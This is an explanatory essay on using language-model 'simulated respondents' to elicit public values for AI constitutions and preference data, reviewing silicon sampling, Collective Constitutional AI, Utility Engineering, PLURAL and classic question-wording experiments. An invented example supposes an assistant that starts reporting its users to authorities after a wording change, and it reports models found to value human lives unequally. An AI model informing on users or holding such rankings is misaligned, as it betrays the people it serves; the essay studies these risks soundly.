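# How sensitive simulated public opinion is to question wording when it is used to set AI values

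## What is a simulated respondent, and how does it answer a question about values?

A simulated respondent is a language model that a researcher has told to answer a question as some described person would. A set of them representing a population is called a simulated sample or, in much of the literature, a "silicon sample". Simulated samples are appealing because finding real people at random and persuading them to answer takes labour and money, while a model can answer the same questionnaire in the roles of a thousand different people with little of either. Some companies already ask a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling. In it, Courtney Kennedy, the center's head of survey methods, objects that polls exist to give actual people a voice.

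Much of this work concerns elections and social attitudes, but researchers can also ask real or simulated people what an AI system should prefer or how it should behave. This is called value elicitation. Some researchers propose using the simulated answers to train a model, either through a constitution (a written list of principles) or through preference data (records of which of two outcomes or responses someone preferred). Whether that is wise depends a good deal on what a simulated answer consists of.

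### A text predictor and the characters it can play

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2022), the study that gave silicon sampling its name, uses the example "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is changed to "eat", "bananas" might get the high probability and "home" the low one. To write a sentence, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

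The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers train the model to predict how books, articles, forum threads and computer code continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that to continue a forum argument well, a model has to capture how each participant writes and what each one wants. A good enough predictor of text can therefore produce many characters, which these researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, call personas.

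Developers turn a language model into a chatbot in a further phase called post-training. They format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model until the Assistant's turns are helpful and accurate. The model still writes each reply by continuing a document. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is best understood as one more persona that has been heavily refined, though they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains.

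With a persona prompt, a researcher asks the model for somebody else's answer. The style of these prompts has changed over the years. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories covering politics ("Politically, I am a strong Republican"), race, gender, income and age, and had the model continue them. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, wrote the record of an experiment and stopped mid-sentence, at "Ms. Olson indicated that the sentence was", then changed the surname and title to simulate another participant. Recent prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant. The one in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) opens with "You are a resident of Baltimore answering a local survey" and continues with a real resident's profile and earlier answers. The one in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population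 Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to predict how the person would answer, which makes the task as much forecasting as impersonation.

A simulated respondent may answer partly as the Assistant instead of as the person it is meant to simulate. When Aher and colleagues asked simulated members of the public for obscure quantities, most of those produced by newer GPT models gave the exact melting point of aluminium. Earlier models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect that the training that makes assistants truthful is the cause.

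### One question, from prompt to percentage

Here is an invented example: the people, the question and all the numbers are made up. A company wants to know what its AI assistant should do when a user lets slip something dangerous. It writes this question:

> An AI assistant learns that its user is hiding a safety defect in a product. What should the assistant do?
>
> A. Keep the conversation confidential.
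> B. Urge the user to report the defect, and do nothing more.
> C. Report the defect to the authorities.

The first persona is Denise, 58, a school bus driver in Ohio who goes to church most weeks and has voted for both parties. The researcher writes a prompt containing her description, the question, the options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.12, "B" 0.48 and "C" 0.20. The remaining 0.20 goes to text that isn't one of the options, such as the beginning of "As a bus driver, I".

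Some bookkeeping follows. Several tokens can express one answer, so the researcher adds their probabilities together; Argyle and colleagues did this for "Trump", "trump", "Donald" and other variants after the words "In 2016, I voted for". Next comes a division by the total probability of all valid answers, which Aher and colleagues call the validity rate, *Z*:

*p*(option) = (probability of that option's text) / *Z*

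For Denise, *Z* is 0.12 + 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.80, and dividing each option's probability by *Z* gives 0.15, 0.60 and 0.25. Aher and colleagues recommend revising a prompt until *Z* is close to 1 before looking at the outcome, so that nobody revises it toward a result they like.

The computer then draws an answer, which will be B six times in ten and C one time in four. The simulated Denise may switch answers if she is run again, so she does not hold an opinion the way a real bus driver does. The probabilities are the shares that each answer would get over endlessly many runs. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.7, which Argyle and colleagues used when they had the model write text, the probability of option B rises from 0.60 to about 0.70, and the probabilities of the less likely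 answers shrink.

Researchers cannot always read the probabilities directly, because some companies release them only for the few most likely tokens. They can instead ask the model to write its choice, to reason before choosing, or to state a percentage for each option. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, has one prompt that asks for a single answer and another that asks for probabilities that sum to 1. A percentage that the model writes is generated text, and may differ from the probability inside the model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that in models with post-training, the probabilities of the first token often fail to match the answer given in text. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting an answer across 32 million simulated responses and found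 significant differences between the methods.

The researcher then repeats the procedure with other personas. Four are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Invented persona | A: confidential | B: urge the user | C: report | Answer drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denise, 58, bus driver | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | B |
| Marcus, 24, software tester | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
| Ruth, 71, retired nurse | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | C |
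| Luis, 39, electrician | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B |

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two ways to turn such rows into a result for the group. One is to count the personas' answers and divide by the number of personas, which gives 25% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. The other is to average the distributions, which gives 17.5%, 52.5% and 30%. With a thousand personas instead of four, and answers drawn from these same probabilities, the two results would be nearly the same. But a researcher who always records each persona's most likely answer gets 0%, 75% and 25%, and a bigger sample would still show no support for confidentiality (A).

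Suppose the company averages the simulated answers and reports that 52.5% of the simulated public want the assistant to urge the user and leave it there. This figure summarizes guesses about kinds of people, not the answers of individuals in the usual sense. Denise's row in the table, for example, is a guess about people like Denise. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared synthetic answers with those of the real people behind the personas. The synthetic answers came close to the average for people with the same characteristics but matched the particular person only weakly. The study calls them "simulations of persona-conditioned expectations".

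### Where the method came from

*Out of One, Many* appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. The study used GPT-3, a now-obsolete model that OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right backstory could elicit a given group's bias. Most researchers at the time treated a model's bias as a single defect to remove. Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups.

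Silicon sampling was their answer to a separate difficulty, namely that the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate. Let *V* be a vote and *B* a backstory. The overall vote is then

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*)

with the sum running over all backstories. GPT-3's own mix of backstories, *P*(*B*), is skewed. So Argyle and colleagues took the mix from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and relied on GPT-3 only for *P*(*V* | *B*), the vote of a person with a given background.

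GPT-3's simulated votes were fairly close to those in the survey. Among voters for the two main parties, Mitt Romney's share in 2012 was 39.1% in the simulation and 40.4% in the survey. Donald Trump's simulated share was 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7% in the survey, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. Simulated and real votes also matched closely for individual respondents (correlations of 0.90 to 0.94), except among people who leaned toward neither party. In another of the studies, people read short lists of words about Democrats and Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human-written lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by a human.

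Votes are an easy subject for such a test, though. The backstories included party and ideology, and most Americans could guess a person's vote from those. Aher and colleagues also remark that internet text is full of links between demographic traits and political answers. There is no comparable link between being a bus driver in Ohio and having a particular view on whether chatbots should report their users. Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to American politics and called for checking fidelity in each new domain. They suggested using silicon samples before collecting human data, for example to pilot different question wordings.

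Models have improved greatly since then, but simulated samples have improved less. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested GPT 5.4 and found that its samples still diverged meaningfully from the human ones. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five Pew colleagues reported that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly.

### What changes when the question changes

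Survey researchers have long known that phrasing a question differently can change people's answers, which is called a wording effect. In the company's question, option B could end with "and then stay silent" instead of "and do nothing more". The assistant would behave identically, but staying silent sounds guilty, so some people might switch to option C. Among real respondents, a change of phrase can shift answers by several percentage points, as Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* shows for assisted dying.

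A question-order effect occurs when answering one question influences the answer to the next. If the company first asks whether an AI assistant should protect its users' privacy, people who say yes may then be more likely to choose confidentiality. An option-order effect comes from how the answers are arranged or labelled. For example, "Report the defect to the authorities itself" may gain support when it appears first on a screen, or last in a list that an interviewer reads over the phone.

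A neutral rewording is a change to a question that should not affect people's answers, such as replacing "learns" with "finds out" or misspelling "assistant". We can only guess that a rewording is neutral until someone tests both versions on people.

The standard way to test whether wording changes people's answers is a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Because the split is random, Pew Research Center can attribute a significant difference between the halves to a wording effect, meaning that the wording changed how people answered.

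A model's sensitivity to its prompt is different from the public's sensitivity to question wording, though both can change the percentage. Aher and colleagues described the models of their day as "highly sensitive to prompt wording", and they meant any wording, including parts that no human respondent sees, such as the form of the backstory or the instruction to reply with one letter. Research reviewed in *Probable but Not Valid* finds that the order and labels of the options also strongly affect models' survey answers. So when a simulated percentage moves after a change of phrase, the percentage alone can't show whether the model has reproduced how the public would react or has reacted to a feature of the text that wouldn't affect the public.

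This is a nuisance for a company that only wants a rough idea of opinion, but it is more serious when the percentage is used in training. Suppose, in another invented example, that the company runs its simulation with "and then stay silent", and option B falls from 52.5% to 41% while option C rises from 30% to 43%. Option C, that the assistant should report the defect itself, is now the most popular answer. The company writes that into the constitution, and its assistant starts informing on users. An employee's choice between two ways of ending a sentence has helped to set the AI's values, even though public opinion hasn't changed and nobody at the company made a decision about informing on users.

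## How would simulated respondents be used to set an AI's values?

The invented company turned one survey question into one principle. Researchers who put such questions to real members of the public collected hundreds of statements and tens of thousands of votes. A simulation would replace or extend their procedure. Someone chooses the wording at almost every step of that procedure, including steps that simulated respondents would not change.

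### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first language model trained on principles supplied by the public. The team, from Anthropic and a research organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this requirement had brought in more spam. The sample therefore represents Americans who already follow the subject.

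The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They first read instructions explaining that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, that AI researchers were running it, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. They were then asked for principles. Asking for complaints, or for judgments of particular replies, might have produced a different list, and Huang and colleagues think they could have shown participants examples of how a model behaves.

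The researchers also wrote 21 "seed statements" to give the first participants something to vote on and a format to copy. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed things outside the scope. Seven seeds drew on the constitution Anthropic was already using. Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But at least four seeds reached the final constitution almost word for word, including the one against being "threatening or aggressive" and the one against endorsing "torture, slavery or cruelty". Participants might well have proposed the same ideas without the seeds, but probably in different words.

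Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement of their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything irrelevant, and reworded some of the rest. For example, they expanded "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI and its users. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. That statement is close to option C in the invented company's question, and it would be relevant today because an AI agent with access to email can report its user.

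To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups by their votes, and found two. The score of a statement *s* is the product, over the groups *g*, of the estimated probability that a member agrees with it:

*GAC*(*s*) = Π *P*(agree | *g*, *s*)

A statement that one group strongly supports and the other rejects gets a low score, even if the first group is much larger. The researchers accepted statements in order from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

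Suppose that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, and it narrowly fails. If a gentler verb raises agreement in the second group to 81%, the score rises to 0.729 and the statement enters the constitution. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably near the cutoff, and a wording effect of one percentage point could have decided whether some of them were included. Huang and colleagues describe no split-ballot experiment on the statements, and they list tests of how sensitive the result is to their choices as future work.

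Three researchers then merged similar statements. For example, they combined "AI should never control humans" and "AI should not rule human" into "The AI should never control, rule or lead humans or try to do so". Participants had voted on the two original statements but not on the merged one.

The last rewrite turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses, because the training method requires principles in that form. The sentence about control became "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the rewrite replaced a flat prohibition with a comparison, so if both responses are controlling, the principle favours the less controlling one.

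The training method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed. A model first revises its own responses according to the principles in a constitution and is trained on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of responses using the same principles, and its choices replace the human preference labels used in other methods. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two models were about equally good at mathematics and language understanding. So changing the constitution does change the model, although the team had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

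Simulated respondents could write the statements, cast the votes or do both. Whoever runs the process would still write the invitation, merge the statements and change "never" to "least likely", and would also have to choose the wording of the persona prompt.

### A citizen assembly without citizens

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fully replaced human respondents with simulated ones in *Utility Engineering*, a paper led by the Center for AI Safety. Most of the paper is about the preferences that language models already have. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models choose more consistently, as if they were ranking the outcomes by a number, called utility. Some of the rankings were troubling, such as those that valued human lives unequally. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a citizen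 assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to work through a contentious issue. They tested this proposal with a simulated assembly.

The researchers formed 12,746 pairs from 373 outcomes, about 18% of all possible pairs. The paper's examples of outcomes include "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "You receive a kayak". Its standard question presents two outcomes as options A and B and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

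For each pair, the researchers drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. They then made each person a Democrat or a Republican with equal probability. This leaves out independents and makes party unrelated to everything else in the profile, so a rancher in Wyoming and a social worker in Vermont are equally likely to be Republicans.

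The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to play every citizen. They instructed it to consider biases and beliefs that fit each citizen's profile, and even to speak with a fitting accent, though only the vote counted. They also told it not to assume "far left ideologies" for Democrats or "moderate ideologies" for Republicans. Both instructions would tend to shift the assembly to the right. The researchers may have been correcting for the left-leaning bias that they and others have found in language models, but they don't explain the instructions or give any survey figures used to calibrate them.

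The six votes then became a training target. If four of the six citizens preferred option A, the target *p* was 4/6, or about 0.67. With so few voters, chance has a large effect. If the wider population of simulated citizens were evenly divided on a question, six of them would split three to three only 31% of the time, and at least five would agree 22% of the time. These chance errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but a bias shared by all the questions does not.

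The model that learned from the votes was a smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training works by reducing a penalty, called a loss. For a question *q* with answers *o*₁ and *o*₂, the loss was

*L* = −*p* log *P*(*o*₁ | *q*) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(*o*₂ | *q*)

averaged over the training questions, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to an answer. With a target of 0.67, the loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when the model gives option A a probability of 0.67. If the model were 95% sure of A, the loss would be 1.03. Researchers call such a target "soft", because the model learns to be divided where the voters were divided instead of always siding with the majority. A second loss term kept the model's other abilities intact. It grew with the squared distance between the model's internal activations on ordinary text and those of the original model.

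Mazeika and colleagues trained the model on 10,196 of the questions and kept 2,550 for testing. On the test questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% of the time after.

This figure measures agreement with simulated citizens. No humans voted on these questions, so it could be just as high if the simulated majority were wrong about the public most of the time, as long as a model could learn its errors. At the start, a small model with no persona already agreed with the assembly on almost three questions in four. Perhaps many of the pairs had an obvious answer, or perhaps the simulated citizens' votes partly reflected preferences that the two Llama models share.

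The researchers also report that the training reduced political bias. They mapped models and American politicians by their preferences among 150 policy proposals, and the retrained model moved away from the cluster where most models sit. But Mazeika and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that Llama-3.3-70B, the model that had played the citizens, also simulated the politicians' answers. They call the training method a "proof-of-concept", which seems fair, because the experiment established that a set of votes can reshape a model's choices, regardless of where the votes come from.

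In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in one order and ten times in the other, then combined the answers. They also tried different phrasings, typos, other option labels and six languages besides English, and the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed much the same. But the models weren't simulating anyone in these tests. For the simulated assembly, the researchers describe one vote per citizen on each question and don't mention rewording the questions or swapping the order of the options.

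Another of their findings suggests why swapping the order of the options would have been worthwhile. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever of the two came first. The researchers interpret this as how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter, and combining the answers from both orders gives an even split. If the simulated citizens had the same habit and saw only one order, six indifferent citizens could vote unanimously for A. The smaller model would then learn a firm preference that none of the simulated citizens held.

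The word "you" may have caused a different problem. It appears in several of the paper's example outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". A citizen would take "you" to mean themselves, but it refers to an AI when the trained model gets the same question without a persona. If the assembly voted on outcomes like these, its members answered a question about their own lives, and the model learned the result as a preference about itself.

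### Preference data from invented users

Preference data for chatbots usually consists of triplets, each containing a user's prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training on them makes a model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. A simulated respondent can compare two responses as easily as it can answer a survey, so researchers have begun to produce triplets without asking people.

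In 2024, Castricato and colleagues released PERSONA, a dataset of synthetic user profiles and the preferences a language model generated for them. In *FSPO* (2025), Singh, Hsu and colleagues complain that PERSONA's creators did not show that training on it helps a model adapt to individuals.

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) is meant to adapt a model to individual users. It trains the model to predict what a new user would like from a handful of that user's choices, which requires training data from many different users. Singh and colleagues judged collecting this data from people "difficult and time-consuming", so they had publicly available models generate more than a million preferences instead.

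They found that the invented data had to be varied and that each invented user had to be consistent. For variety, they prompted a model to list several viewpoints on a question before it wrote any responses. For consistency, they checked whether a persona's description was detailed enough to determine which response the persona would prefer. If it wasn't, a model refined the description until it was. This makes sense for teaching a model to adapt, because the model can learn little from a user with no clear preference. But it would be a bad way to portray the public, because real people are often undecided and this procedure removes that indecision.

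Singh and colleagues then compared personalized responses with those of a model that had no such training. The personalized responses won 87% of the time on average with synthetic users and 70% of the time with real people who asked open-ended questions. These figures are not strictly comparable because the first covers three kinds of task and the second only one. Still, a 70% win rate among people who had no part in the training is good evidence that simulated preferences can teach a model something useful about real ones. In this case, the model learned how to interpret choices that users still made themselves, and the researchers deliberately studied everyday questions instead of controversial ones about values.

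### Real opinions in generated words

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, start from opinions that people gave to a human interviewer in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running academic surveys and holds the answers of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do or value and dropped 18 groups about personal habits or the state of the world. They then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education.

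A language model receives one respondent's profile and their actual answers to a group of questions, then writes five dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. It also writes two responses to each dilemma. The preferred response fits the person's answers, and the other takes a contrasting view. A second prompt is used to expand both responses to the length of an ordinary chatbot reply. For example, if a respondent told the interviewer that family matters more than leisure, the model might write a dilemma about a user deciding whether to cancel a holiday to look after a parent. The preferred response reflects the respondent's opinion, but a model wrote the entire dilemma and the respondent never saw it.

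The result is a set of about 500,000 triplets. Agarwal and colleagues checked how much of the original survey's information the triplets preserved by using a simple classifier to identify which of five countries a respondent came from. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time with the survey answers and 78.0% with the generated triplets, compared with 20% for guessing. The triplets lost some of the differences between countries but kept most of them.

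They also tested whether using real survey answers helped. They built a second dataset by the same two steps and with the same number of examples, but conditioned the model on invented people from a collection called PersonaHub instead of on survey answers. They then compared the trained models with India's cultural profile in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers in 62 societies. Training on the invented people brought a model 7.0% closer to that profile, while training on the survey-based data brought it 18.1% closer. By this measure, about three-fifths of the larger gain came from the real answers. However, this is one comparison for one country, and another language model scored the responses.

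In a separate test, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. They picked the survey-trained model's response as more typical of their country's values with a probability of 0.66 when the other response came from the original model. This preference was clear in India and Japan but could have been chance in Brazil. When the other response came from a model trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by some 3,500 real annotators, the overall probability fell to 0.57, a preference that may also be due to chance. So triplets that a model wrote from survey answers compared well with triplets from people. However, models trained for different countries retained only about 18% of the variation among the countries' real profiles.

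A similar division of labour is possible for constitutions. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Grounded Constitutional AI, which uses two collections of human writing. In the first, PRISM, people from 75 countries described the principles an AI should follow. In the second, HelpSteer2, annotators explained why they preferred one chatbot response to another. Versions of GPT-4.1 rephrase each contribution as one or more general principles, clustering software groups similar principles, and GPT-4.1 summarises each group. The method keeps the summaries that best predict people's preferences or lie closest to the centre of what people wrote.

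Here a model does the rewording that Huang and colleagues did by hand, and it can change the meaning in much the same way, although no simulated respondent takes part. One participant wrote, "Do not show me any vile or unethical responses." The model changed this to "AI should not provide vile or unethical responses", which turns a request about what one person sees into a rule for everybody.

Bell and colleagues also give an example of how a model can guess people's reasons wrongly. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies ask for clarification, and an annotator prefers the longer one because the shorter one seems a little snarky and dismissive. A model that saw only the choice could easily guess that the annotator likes detail. In a survey, people preferred Bell and colleagues' constitution to one that a model had inferred from preferences alone. The stated reasons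 may not have made the difference, since the winning constitution also drew on the PRISM statements.

People's requests also varied with the setting. Annotators who were comparing responses wrote mostly about directness and helpfulness, while people who described their principles in general terms brought up tone, fairness and safety far more often. These were different people, so this was not a split-ballot experiment, but Bell and colleagues plausibly suggest that a chatbot that already behaves well gives annotators few occasions to think about safety. Anyone using a simulated sample would also have to choose a setting, and that choice would influence which values came out.

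### How much the simulated answers decide

These projects differ in how much they leave to people.

| Work | What people supplied | What a language model supplied before training |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Statements, votes and the final wording | Nothing |
| Bell and colleagues | Reasons and statements of values | The wording of the principles |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Answers to a values survey | Dilemmas and responses |
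| Singh and colleagues | A few choices by each user of the finished model | Users and their preferences |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Census profiles | Votes |

Simulated answers have the least influence in drafting and pretesting, where they only affect what researchers later show real people. Argyle and colleagues suggested piloting survey questions on simulated respondents, and the same method could work for a constitution. A team could show simulated participants a hundred possible seed statements, drop the ones that cause confusion and give the rest to the public. This would be cheaper and faster than the pilots that Huang and colleagues ran with people, and the public could still reject a bad draft.

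Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, pretested a similar procedure. They propose a constitution that citizens keep amending through a committee, and they simulated 1,000 citizens to see whether malicious ones could wreck it. The simulated citizens follow simple probability rules and are not language models. For example, an honest citizen's proposal is harmful 5% of the time, while a proposal from a citizen trying to slip in harmful rules is harmful 90% of the time. Assuming honest developers held half of the committee's seats, harmful provisions stayed below a tenth of the constitution in at least 95% of runs until more than 55% of the citizens were malicious. The simulation can't be used to test the effects of wording, because its provisions have no text, only a hidden label. None of the teams in the table tested a constitution's wording on simulated respondents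 either.

A model has more influence when it is used to fill gaps in human data. PLURAL is a documented example, which Agarwal and colleagues justify by its coverage. PRISM reaches 75 countries, but more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and Britain, and Community Alignment covers only three countries outside the West. The values survey sent trained interviewers to representative samples of people all over the world, on a scale that Agarwal and colleagues consider "beyond what any feasible annotation effort could achieve". Their own study partly supports this, because they could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on the crowdsourcing platform they used. As a result, nobody in those two countries checked what the models had produced from their compatriots' answers.

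Researchers could also fill gaps within a single project. Participants in the Polis process voted on only some of the statements, and a model could predict how they would have voted on the rest. Huang and colleagues did not try this.

In full replacement, all the answers are simulated. PERSONA, the training data for FSPO and the simulated assembly all work this way, though all three are research projects. The main advantages are speed and cost. The assembly used six citizens for each of 12,746 questions and cast 76,476 votes, twice as many as the 1,002 Americans cast, and the researchers could have run it again overnight with different questions. Simulation can also cover people a survey leaves out. Huang and colleagues had to exclude anyone who did not follow AI news, whereas a census profile can describe a person who has never heard of a chatbot. Mazeika and colleagues think the census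 profiles guarantee that the assembly is demographically representative, and they hope for more advanced simulations of assemblies.

Participants in the Polis process who saw a badly worded statement could pass on it, write a better one or complain through a feedback form. The simulated citizens could only choose between two outcomes, and their votes went straight into the training data.

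## How far do wording, order and context move people's own answers?

Survey researchers have used split-ballot experiments since the 1940s to test how changing a question changes people's answers. Kalton and Schuman (1982) reviewed the first four decades of this work in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* and concluded that "survey questioning is not a precision tool". In one of their examples, question order affected even people's reports of their own income. Telephone interviewers narrowed down each family's income with a series of yes-or-no questions. The share of respondents reporting a family income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% when the series started at $5,000 and went up, and 63.7% when it started at $25,000 and went down.

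Payslips could show which of those figures was closer to the truth, but there is no similar record to check an opinion against. Kalton and Schuman point out that a split-ballot experiment on opinions therefore tests only consistency. It can show that answers depend on the wording, but it usually can't show which wording is best. If a company gets 52% from one version of a question and 41% from another, interviewing more people won't show which figure reflects what the public really thinks.

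### Changing a few words

Donald Rugg published the best-known wording experiment in 1941. Some Americans were asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should forbid them. According to CBS News, 75% of the first group would not allow the speeches, but only 54% of the second would forbid them. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it mean the same thing, so the choice of verb changed the result by 21 percentage points.

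One explanation is that people without a firm view say no to both questions. Their "no" then counts against the speeches in one version and for them in the other. Hippler and Schwarz found support for this in four experiments with 1,008 German adults (*Not forbidding isn't allowing*). Holleman likewise concludes in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* that people translate similar attitudes into different answers.

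The effect also appears outside the United States. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) cites 36 replications in ten countries and seven languages, though these used convenience samples rather than cross-sections of the public. The size of the effect is hard to predict. The gap between the two verbs has been large on some questions, absent on others and occasionally reversed.

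Most of Rugg's respondents opposed the speeches in both versions of the question, so either verb would have given a researcher the same majority view. The wording could still change the outcome when a decision needs more than a simple majority. If a constitutional ban required two-thirds support, for example, this one would have passed with "not allow" and failed with "forbid".

A larger effect appeared in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. In the mid-1980s, its interviewers asked some people whether the country was spending too little on "welfare" and others whether it was spending too little on "assistance to the poor". The share who answered "too little" was about 40 percentage points higher for assistance to the poor. These may not be two versions of the same question, because "welfare" brings particular programmes to mind. Kalton and Schuman make the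 more general point that some wording effects turn out to be differences in content, while others have no such explanation. Someone drafting questions about an AI could still change the subject without noticing, for example by writing "keep a user's secrets" instead of "protect a user's privacy".

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested a subtler change in 1974, asking Americans whether someone who opposed all churches and religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, or "allowed the freedom to speak". The two extra words add no information, but support rose from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries between 2013 and 2015. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but in the other six countries the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

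The effect tended to be larger where people attached more importance to freedom. It was also harder to detect than in 1974, because at least 79% of people in every country would already allow the speech without the extra words. Still, adding those words was neutral for Icelanders but persuasive for Germans, so a researcher who tests a rewording in one country can't assume it will be neutral in another.

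### What came before the question

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters from other countries, and 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, so the order of the questions decided which side had the majority. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, link such results to a norm of even-handedness that the earlier question brings to mind.

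Later tests found a weaker effect. It was considerably smaller when Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. Silber and colleagues describe 36 more recent samples, in which North Korea or another country replaced the Communist bloc. Only 36% of these samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. The effect was clear in the combined data, though, and the samples differed no more than chance would explain, so many were probably too small to detect it.

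Stark and colleagues retested two other order effects from the same era, with 25,640 people in 12 countries. They used probability samples of each country's general population, unlike the 36 samples. The first experiment was about donations to political campaigns. In 1947, 23% of Americans would let labour unions donate when that question came first, but 16% would when it followed the same question about businesses. Support for letting businesses donate rose from 14% when that question came first to 24% when it came second.

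In the new surveys, support for business donations again rose when that question came second in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, by roughly four to six points. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were the more popular donors, support for union donations rose instead, by 5.2 points in each country. The order made no significant difference in Germany, Norway or Sweden, which Stark and colleagues had classed as countries without a clear favourite. So the effect replicates, but researchers need to know what people think of both groups before they can predict its direction.

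The other experiment produced a more dependable effect. In 1979, 60.7% of Americans said that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children. Only 48.1% said so when the question came right after one about abortion when there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Stark and colleagues found a significant drop in all of the 12 countries except Japan. The order never moved answers to the question about the defect by more than 3.5 points.

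The table below compares this order effect with the effect of adding "the freedom". All figures are changes in percentage points, and a country has two figures where the researchers had two samples.

| Country | Support for allowing the speech after adding "the freedom" | Support for legal abortion (no more children) after the question on a birth defect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +2.1, +3.8 | −10.2, −5.5 |
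| Germany | +4.3, +8.0 | −20.8, −20.6 |
| Canada | +3.5 | −8.0 |
| Netherlands | +4.1 | −11.9 |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | −11.0 |
| Norway | +1.9 | −10.7 |
| Sweden | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Denmark | +0.5 | −9.9 |
| Iceland | −0.1 | −10.4 |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | −12.7 |
| France | −0.9 | not tested |
| Portugal | not tested | −14.4 |
| Japan | not tested | +1.7 |

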